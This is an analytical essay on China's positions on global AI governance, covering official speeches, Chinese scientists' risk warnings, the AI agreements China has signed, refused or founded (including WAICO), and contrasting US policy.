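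In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he wrote that this would require cooperation with China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

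A day later a reporter asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI had joined. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), was milder and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

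Beijing's hostility to Amodei's terms is easy to understand, because he wanted China to help slow AI development while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls. That looks like a frozen-gap treaty, which a country that is behind would reject unless it was very frightened. Beijing might respond differently to an even-handed offer from the US government, but it has not received one. On the same weekend, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI, wins".

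Chinese officials have kept to this position since then. At the Security Council in November, Zhang's successor Fu Cong defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and again objected to technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security, Elbalad News reported in *الصين*. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, warned the same month against exclusive groups in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

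### What officials mean by "equal"

Chinese officials say they want all countries to have an equal say, whereas advocates of the equal-seat argument usually picture only China and the United States negotiating with the same power. Sun asked for "inclusive and equal participation, decision-making and benefits" in a passage about giving developing countries more say. In the Initiative, the foreign ministry called for equal rights for all countries "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Mao said in June 2026 that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily (2026).

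A forum where every state has a say and decisions are made by consensus has an obvious attraction for Beijing, because China could block any rule it disliked. It already has the same veto as the United States in the Security Council. But in a consensus body, the United States and every other government could block rules too, and nearly 200 states seem unlikely to agree unanimously on a strict ceiling for AI training. If Downs and colleagues are right that small groups can sometimes agree on stricter rules than large ones, the forum China prefers is a poor place to negotiate a strict treaty.

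Beijing is flexible about the forum. It agreed with Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and it has backed a Chinese AI safety body that works largely outside the UN. But a treaty between only two countries would be awkward for Beijing to present, because it could look like the kind of exclusive club that Chinese diplomats have condemned for three years.

China also counts itself among the developing countries it speaks for. In January 2025, Guo accused the United States of depriving "developing countries, including China" of their right to technological progress, as reported in Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, thinks China's claim to be a developing country becomes harder to sustain as its economic power grows. The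 claim remains useful to China because it can seek fairer treatment for itself when it calls for fairness to poor countries.

The demand for equality also covers access to technology. The Initiative in substance calls for an "equal right to develop and use AI", and it objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Guo's January 2025 remarks show what officials have in mind. Responding to new American restrictions on exports of AI chips and model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), he said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security and misused export controls to suppress China. Xi made a similar complaint in Shanghai, clearly about the United States, though he named no country.

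Chinese officials ask for equal access to AI chips as well as an equal say in the rules. Washington would find this hard to accept, because it would have to give up its chip export controls, which are its main tool for staying ahead.

Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, shares the officials' complaint about national security. In remarks published in East View Press' *AI for good*, Zhang said that abuse of the concept of security had severely damaged trust in technology cooperation. If many people in Beijing see the chip controls as that kind of abuse, an American offer to discuss safety while keeping every control in place may make little progress.

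The official texts fit the codification argument less well, because Chinese officials mostly say that each country should keep its own rules. Zhang Jun wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its "national conditions", and the Initiative includes "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Xi did ask for more alignment of governance rules and technical standards, so the position isn't purely defensive. But a government that insists on its right to set its own AI rules would have some trouble telling American companies to follow Chinese rules on training data.

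### Limits and inspections

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would require China to accept a limit on AI training and some way for foreigners to verify it. In the texts from Zhang's speech to Guo's briefings, no one offers to accept either.

The closest thing to a proposed limit on AI capabilities is Zhang's 2023 statement that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Read literally, this is a request not to build certain technologies. However, he addressed it to companies rather than states, and did not say which technologies were too risky or who would decide. The later texts do not repeat the request. They cover monitoring, testing and emergency response, all of which are compatible with building ever more powerful models.

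There is even less on inspection. In the Initiative, the ministry wanted developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it did not say who would do this. The Action Plan mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" in a list of ways to help developing countries. Mutual recognition normally means that one country accepts the results of another's tests. That would save developers from passing two sets of tests, but it would not give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres. It also requires trust, which Trump's adviser David Sacks says is missing.

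An equal right to develop AI need not rule out a cap. A Chinese negotiator could accept a cap that applied to every country on the ground that it respects "equal rules", or reject it by arguing that "equal opportunities" means China must first be allowed to catch up.

The absence of an offer is therefore only weak evidence that China would refuse. Governments rarely reveal their concessions in conference speeches, and the United States has not offered a cap either. By the same reasoning, China's friendly statements about cooperation are mostly weak evidence of its priorities. Promises that require spending are better evidence. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. An action plan released the same day covers wider access to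 computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Spending to spread AI might win China poorer countries' support for a treaty, but it does nothing to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

### Xi on loss of control

Near the end of his Shanghai speech, Xi said "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger with the Politburo in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general.

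Chinese policy documents have long required AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is more specific, and Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She also noticed that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models as well as what people do with them.

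The idea had come up in Chinese diplomacy before. Zhang had spoken in 2023 of preventing "risks beyond human control", and in March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington compared AI development to opening Pandora's box. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI had also called for practical measures like those in Xi's speech, including technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi's words matter mainly because he is China's top leader and he spoke in public. He had made his fullest earlier remarks on AI at Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them.

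The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, takes the speech as a sign that China wants to coordinate. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements. In one from January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" within the UN.

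The memo makes a good case that Chinese officials have wanted to talk about AI governance for years. But wanting to talk is much less than accepting limits, and MIRI's choice of quotations understates the difference. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he objected to overstretching national security and to putting one country's security above others'. That complaint was almost certainly about American controls on China. MIRI also leaves out Zhang's sentence about companies avoiding risky technologies, even though it would have helped its case.

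Views in the DigiChina forum are more cautious. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's worry that a model might pursue goals its makers did not intend. A day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal carried an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. She thinks reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models don't settle the matter, because the aim could be to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

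Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" but suggests it has a commercial and diplomatic motive. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expects more testing of Chinese models before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. She also thinks Beijing sees a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese open-source AI, and she reads the founding of WAICO, China's new AI cooperation organisation, as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance.

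Xi may well have several of these motives at once, but they would lead him to favor different treaties. A government that mainly wants customers to trust its models would welcome common tests and incident reports, which make the models look safer, but not a ceiling that left it with less to sell. A government that seriously expected to lose control of AI might accept the ceiling. Xi's Shanghai speech is consistent with either motive. In a November speech at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community* (Xi, 2026), he presented AI purely as a source of growth. Because this was an economic summit, his failure to mention risk is weak evidence of his motives.

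### The scientists who are worried

Some of China's leading AI scientists have been far blunter than its officials. Several of them are connected with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as the Chinese counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

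CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in its English name. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed it, wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine its exact relationship with the government.

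The document that CnAISDA shared at its launch goes further than any of the official speeches. It proposes that the international community should keep track of the most advanced AI systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also proposes scientific agreement on red lines, and early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This tracking would presumably require companies or governments to report their systems, which is a first step towards verification. Even this document discusses distributing and running dangerous models but does not mention training them. Curbing distribution would also be hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-source AI, because once a company has published a model, nobody can take it back. Fu herself has defended open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems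 easier to find.

Andrew Yao, one of CnAISDA's leaders, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk.

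Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), complained on the same panel that existing regional and bilateral AI agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xue also co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

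Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wants China and the United States to rebuild trust so that they can address AI's "existential risks". A CISS paper gives a more immediate reason for the two governments to talk, which is that one might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack during a crisis. Hotlines and shared incident reports would help with this even if neither country stopped training new models.

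Concern about AI does not always lead Chinese scientists to support limits. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter logogram, profiles three scientists who have had less Western media coverage. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter, but by 2025 he was arguing for building stronger shields rather than blunting a spear for being too sharp. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of the two would rise at 45 degrees. The law would imply slowing AI development if safety research fell behind, but Zhou emphasizes doing more safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while machines were still rudimentary. He recommended legal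 constraints on misuse and close supervision of research, and thinks truly intelligent machines cannot be completely obedient.

Others in China see AI governance as a contest. An article in China-US Focus presents a distinctly Chinese model of regulation as a way to "seize the initiative in institutional competition". Someone with this view could support a treaty that spread Chinese rules but oppose one that put Chinese and American companies under the same inspectors.

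Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party policy, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. But logogram argues that they have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled its view, and that their warnings are unlikely to be a campaign to fool foreigners. Many of the warnings were in Chinese, at events inside China, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some speakers may give warnings because they enjoy being seen as far-sighted. The speakers are also a small group of prominent people who chose to speak, so their statements cannot show what most Chinese AI researchers, students or citizens think of AI risk, let alone of an international limit.

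### How far the leadership listens

The worried scientists clearly have access to the government. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise for his scientific work in 2024, Xue advises the cabinet, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. It is harder to establish whether they have changed anyone's mind. Singer and colleagues thought that the April 2025 Politburo session, with its warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges", might reflect CnAISDA's influence. They also thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that the group's views were still in the minority in a system focused on growth.

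China's top leaders have taken up scientists' language about AI risk faster than their policy proposals. One suggested early test was whether those leaders would engage with frontier AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and make concrete commitments. Premier Li Qiang called there for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", but the conference's Action Plan contained no specific commitment to restrain frontier development. Xi attended in person a year later and spoke of loss of control, but he made no such commitment either.

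This is still far from what Lao Mein described in 2023, when he wrote that Chinese experts did not see AI risk as a real issue. He was overstating even then. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, Huang had co-written a 2021 paper on the dangers of human-level AI, and both Huang and Zeng had signed the pause letter the month before Lao Mein's post. But they were few and had no national body to speak through. Today the scientist in Lao Mein's imagined Politburo conversation could cite Yao or Xi in support of taking the risk seriously.

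Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI incident could quickly shift Beijing's attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. They add that Chinese leaders may worry most about an incident that starts in a Chinese laboratory, because the state already blocks many foreign AI products from ordinary users. Such an incident would lead first to tighter rules at home, and Beijing would need a treaty only if it also feared what American laboratories might do.

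## Which AI agreements China has signed, refused or founded

Signing a text commits a government more than making a speech does, because other governments can cite the text when they hold it to its word. The table lists the main multilateral texts on AI since 2023. The "led by" column names the host or sponsor, since outsiders can rarely tell who wrote which sentence.

| Text and date | Legal force | Subject | Venue | Led by | China | United States |
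|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Political | Military AI | Summit, The Hague | Netherlands | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political | Frontier AI safety | Summit, England | Britain | Joined | Joined |
| First UN resolution on AI, March 2024 | Political | Safe and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | United States | Joined | Joined |
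| Council of Europe convention, adopted May 2024 | Binding | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Council of Europe | Council members | Outside | Signed |
| UN capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | Political | Access for developing countries | UN General Assembly | China | Joined | Joined |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Political | Military AI | Summit, Seoul | South Korea | Declined | Joined |
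| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Political | Inclusive AI | Summit, Paris | France | Joined | Declined |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN resolution, no limits on AI | Shared facts and discussion | UN General Assembly | Spain and Costa Rica | Joined | Let it pass, then objected |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Political | Military AI | Summit, A Coruña | Spain | Declined | Declined |
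| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Binding | Civilian AI cooperation | Shanghai | China | Founded | Outside |
| Statement on human control, September 2026 | Political | Frontier AI | Margins of the UN General Assembly | Finland and Norway | Outside | Outside |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political | Testing and incident alerts | Paris | France | Outside | Outside |

China joined seven of the twelve agreements, and none of those seven limits what it may build. The United States also joined seven, if letting a UN resolution pass counts as joining. Only two of the twelve are binding, and neither has both countries' signatures.

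In 2023 and 2024, China and the United States often backed the same texts. Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that the Bletchley Declaration was the first international agreement both had signed since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The declaration dealt with possibly "catastrophic" risks from frontier AI, and that subject did not deter China from signing. In March 2024, China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. In July, the United States in turn supported China's resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. More than 140 countries backed it, according to Li and Li (2024) in *Can't leave China out of AI*.

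### The military summits

In February 2023, China and the United States were among more than 60 countries that signed a short call for responsible military use of AI. Reuters described the call as modest. It was issued in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series held outside the UN.

China did not sign the next text, the "Blueprint for Action" that the Seoul summit adopted in September 2024, although it had sent a delegation. The United States signed it. The blueprint called for states to keep human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but it banned nothing, had no legal force and set no penalties. An AFP story carried by Fortune as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) therefore makes the refusal sound worse than it was.

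The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately explain the decision. China may have objected to the breadth of the nuclear clause, which covered every action connected with nuclear use. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden on the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may also have objected to Russia's exclusion, though it had signed at The Hague, where the organisers had not invited Russia either.

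The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, which draws on Chinese sources, reports that 85 countries attended and 35 signed the final declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed. Support had fallen since Seoul, where about 60 countries endorsed the blueprint. Fifty of the countries that attended did not sign, which is a reason for caution about any explanation that applies only to China.

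Li Chijiang, a deputy head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, led China's delegation. According to the ministry's readout, he called on countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapon systems under human control. He also called for the UN to play its due role and for frameworks based on broad consensus. He said China would develop military AI according to its security needs but would not enter an arms race. The readout doesn't include a reason for China's refusal to sign.

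Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, did offer reasons. They are a journalist's commentary, not an official explanation, though a reporter on a Party-run newspaper is unlikely to stray far from what officials find acceptable. As Geopolitechs summarises the article, Jin thought China had doubts about vague phrases such as "responsible use". In Jin's account, China also saw nothing in the declaration to offset the advantage of countries that had developed military AI first, so the framework could entrench Western dominance, and some provisions might carry an ideological bias. Jin also thought that because China was catching up quickly, it needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI.

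Jin saw two further obstacles for both China and the United States. Military AI is so secret that states would struggle to verify compliance with any rule, and each would fear that its rivals were cheating while it followed the rules. The technology is also developing faster than the rules for it. Both governments therefore saw the declaration as incomplete and of little value.

These reasons don't fit together very well. A vague, non-binding declaration would hardly constrain a Chinese weapons programme, and weak verification matters little when there is no duty to verify. China had also signed vague, unverifiable texts in The Hague and at Bletchley. The worry about catching up is more convincing if Beijing expected the principles to become binding rules later, which would make it the frozen-gap objection again.

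Jin attributed much the same motive to the United States. In Jin's account, Washington wanted to protect its lead and keep its freedom to deploy new weapons, and it preferred to write rules with its allies. Jin treated this as selfish in the American case and prudent in the Chinese one, but by this account both countries wanted to remain free to develop military AI. If that is right, both would find a binding treaty on military AI much harder to accept than the declaration they turned down.

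China still takes part in military AI talks inside the UN. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called there for a consensus-based framework with "universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The REAIM summits are neither universal nor part of the UN, so this official principle could explain why China refused to sign in Seoul and A Coruña, but not why it signed in The Hague.

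### Civilian agreements without China

The first binding international treaty on AI was the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU. China did not sign it, but that does not show that China avoids binding rules, because it was not eligible to sign when the convention opened for signature in September 2024. Only Council members, the EU and the other states that had helped to negotiate the convention could do so. China can accede later if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

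China would probably decline an invitation anyway. The convention's preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) grounds its aims in human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and offers cooperation to other states that share those values. Li and Li, writing in China Daily, say China stayed out to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set global norms. They also say that 57 countries and regions signed the convention, but that seems to be the number of states that negotiated it. About ten parties signed on the first day.

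China was also absent from the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the EU launched around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. Its members work together on AI safety research, testing and standards, which Chinese officials say they care about. But a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary safety pledge that 16 companies made at the same summit. Beijing evidently did not mind one of its leading developers making promises in a Western-led forum, as long as they were voluntary.

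China was more notably absent from a joint statement on frontier AI that about 20 countries and the EU issued in September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had persuaded them to issue it. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the signatories asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards and make verification possible. Governments would also meet when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

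Much of this should have suited Beijing, given its official statements on human control and an international institution. Stubb even preferred a body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Greek news site Enikos reported in *AI*, citing an interview with Politico, that he left the venue open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. He was most likely thinking of Trump.

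China may have hesitated over the outside evaluators and the institution that verifies compliance, which go well beyond anything in the Chinese official texts. The timing may also have mattered, because the statement appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Washington, when Beijing had reason to keep its position open. But it is unclear whether anyone asked China to sign. Stubb said he hoped to build momentum and bring in more countries, which suggests he was content to start without the two largest AI powers.

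China's absence from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, is even harder to interpret because only six countries joined. The United States also stayed out. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines.

### WAICO, the organisation China founded

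The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) shows what Beijing proposes when it can choose the venue, subject and members. Premier Li Qiang suggested the organisation in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil and Serbia.

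Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 founding members, none of them from the G7 or the EU. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026), which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November, 16 weeks after the signing. This shows that Beijing can ratify an AI treaty quickly when its leaders want one. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify (Yicai, 2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. The agreement enters into force on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru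 (2026).

Russia's foreign ministry has published the treaty text. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported that Kazakhstan put a draft out for comment until 15 July, the day before the signing. *Intellectual Majority*, a column by Anna Sytnik (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the treaty's main provisions. Sytnik belongs to an expert council on Russia's role in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, so she has no obvious motive to disparage WAICO.

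Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the governing council, so China's vote counts the same as that of Laos or Lesotho. The council tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members voted, 26 could overrule the other 12, even if China were among the 12. China accepted this risk, which is slightly surprising because Chinese officials have usually asked for consensus.

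The risk is slight, though, because of what the council decides. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI. Its stated aims include safety, international cooperation and narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, reports that the organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

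Chinese state media present WAICO's lack of obligations as an attraction. CCTV (2026), the state broadcaster, told prospective members that joining would not place "unnecessary constraints" on their AI development or affect their cooperation with others. It listed training and access to AI technology as the first priority, then matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and then support for the UN. No comparable account of WAICO mentions a ceiling on model training, inspections or a duty to report dangerous models.

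China also has a good deal of informal power, even though members have equal votes. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty and receives the ratifications. The council and the secretariat are the only permanent bodies, and in practice whoever runs the secretariat will prepare most of what the council votes on. Members must take account of different regions when choosing the council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but Sytnik notes that no fixed rotation forces them to share the posts. The organisation has no standing panel of independent scientists, although it intends to help coordinate AI rules and technical standards.

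Money could matter even more. Members pay annual dues, and with the council's approval WAICO can also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, or earn income from joint projects. The agreement does not require a public register of gifts or cap one donor's share, so a rich host could pay for most of the work. China's promised training places and cooperation centres will probably matter more to poorer members than the voting procedure does.

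WAICO is only modest evidence for the equal-seat argument. China will join a binding AI organisation in which each member has one vote, but this one can decide little that could hurt China, and it meets in Shanghai. The United States could have the same vote if it joined, but it shows no interest. Washington presumably thinks one vote would not make up for an agenda set in Shanghai, and Beijing could say the same of a body with its secretariat in Washington. For either country, an equal seat would have to include some control over the staff, the agenda and the budget.

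WAICO counts somewhat against the codification argument. Beijing led the drafting and had a group of friendly governments, so it had a good opportunity to turn its domestic AI rules into treaty law, but it chose an agreement about cooperation instead. Perhaps the other founders would have refused Chinese rules, or Beijing did not want to impose them. It could still export some of them gradually through WAICO's work on standards, which can spread without ratification. But that would be slow, and it would not bind American companies while their government stays outside WAICO.

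### Pressure from Washington

The United States has its own AI group, Pax Silica, which it launched with six allies and partners in December 2025. The group aims to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI systems, and has 25 signatories. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American-backed statement on AI opportunity. The State Department then drafted a letter warning those 35 against "duplicative initiatives" and arguing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported.

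In mid-August the letter was undated and unsent. It did not name China or WAICO, but most readers could have guessed that it referred to them. Sytnik writes that countries that joined the competing Chinese system might lose their place in the American coalition. She calls this a draft political demand because there is no procedure for expelling a country.

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and the American-backed statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Neither agreement forbids joining the other, but Kazakhstan may be the first country to find out whether Washington means what it says. Belonging to both is a sensible precaution for a country that builds no frontier models. The United States gave such countries another reason to join both in June 2026, when it applied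 export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* Governments that had relied on American chips now had to worry about losing access to American models too.

The draft letter suggests that Washington would oppose a treaty written in Beijing. WAICO imposes no limits on American companies or anyone else, so Washington's objection must be mainly to Chinese influence. A Chinese text that did impose limits would meet that objection and several others. Sending the letter would also confirm what Chinese diplomats say about American-led groups, and it would put governments that might carry proposals between the two sides, such as Kazakhstan's and Singapore's, in a harder position.

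### The United States at the UN

The United States supported some global AI governance efforts before 2025. It endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, during Trump's first term, and under Biden it sponsored the 2024 UN resolution and signed the Council of Europe convention. The second Trump administration changed course, and in February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit statement, which China signed.

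That August the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, 2025). Both are mild measures, since the panel only collects evidence and the dialogue only lets governments talk. Yet in September, the day before the launch, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States was the only country to push back, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by two researchers at CSIS, an American think tank.

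CSIS attributes the American position partly to the administration's view that international regulation would slow innovation and that many existing efforts promote values it does not share. The administration would also rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to use American technology. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy goal. Kratsios called the fear of existential risk an "ideological fixation". In the bargaining example, a leader who sees so little danger refuses an equal split.

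Industry leaders have since changed their tone more than the White House has. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Security Council that AI might escape human control. Kratsios again rejected centralised international control there, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Days later Trump announced a voluntary accord under which American companies would monitor their own models and admit outside auditors. He called the pledges "morally binding".

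Because the United States opposes a global AI framework, China can call for one without having to commit to it, and doing so earns goodwill from developing countries whether or not Beijing would accept the result. At the UN in September 2025, China's representative warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS thinks the Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and build influence while the United States withdraws.

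The offers could still be sincere. China was already asking for UN-centred governance in 2023, when Washington was still signing declarations and might have taken up the idea. Its requests were vague then too, so they would have committed China to little even if the United States had agreed. The American refusal mainly leaves outsiders unable to test China's sincerity. If Washington proposed UN talks on how to verify a limit on AI training, Chinese diplomats would have to accept, refuse or find a reason for delay, a choice nobody has yet forced on them. Outsiders would learn something from any of those responses.

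The American and Chinese governments repeated their usual positions at the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open-source models as a public good. Neither position requires Chinese or American developers to stop anything, and a promise of wider access to Chinese models gives Beijing a reason to keep releasing them.

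### What explains the pattern

Whether an agreement is legally binding does little to explain whether China joins it. China turned down non-binding texts in Seoul and A Coruña, and then founded an organisation under a binding agreement. The Council of Europe convention isn't evidence either way, because China was never in a position to sign it. China has not had a fair chance to join a binding treaty with real limits on AI, so its record cannot show how it would respond to one.

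The military subject matter explains China's refusals somewhat better. China declined two of the three REAIM texts, and WAICO excludes military AI. But China signed the REAIM text from The Hague, and it accepted human control of nuclear decisions in a bilateral statement with Biden. It is evidently willing to endorse some statements on military AI, depending on who else is involved. Its refusal in A Coruña is harder to attribute to the subject alone, because the United States had just rejected the same principles and China may have seen no reason to accept them when its main military rival would not.

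Chinese diplomats would explain these choices by the venue. China joined all three General Assembly resolutions in the table, whether the sponsor was China, the United States or a pair of smaller countries. But it also joined texts from summits in The Hague, Bletchley and Paris, so it doesn't require a UN setting. Whether a UN setting would be enough to get China to join is unknown, because the UN resolutions asked so little of anyone that China might well have supported them anywhere.

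Who drafts an agreement matters less to China than its complaints about Western rule-making suggest. It co-sponsored an American resolution and signed declarations organised by Britain, France and the Netherlands. It may still insist on taking part in the drafting, which would fit its distance from the Council of Europe convention and the safety institutes. But taking part was not enough in Seoul and A Coruña, where China sent delegations and still refused to sign.

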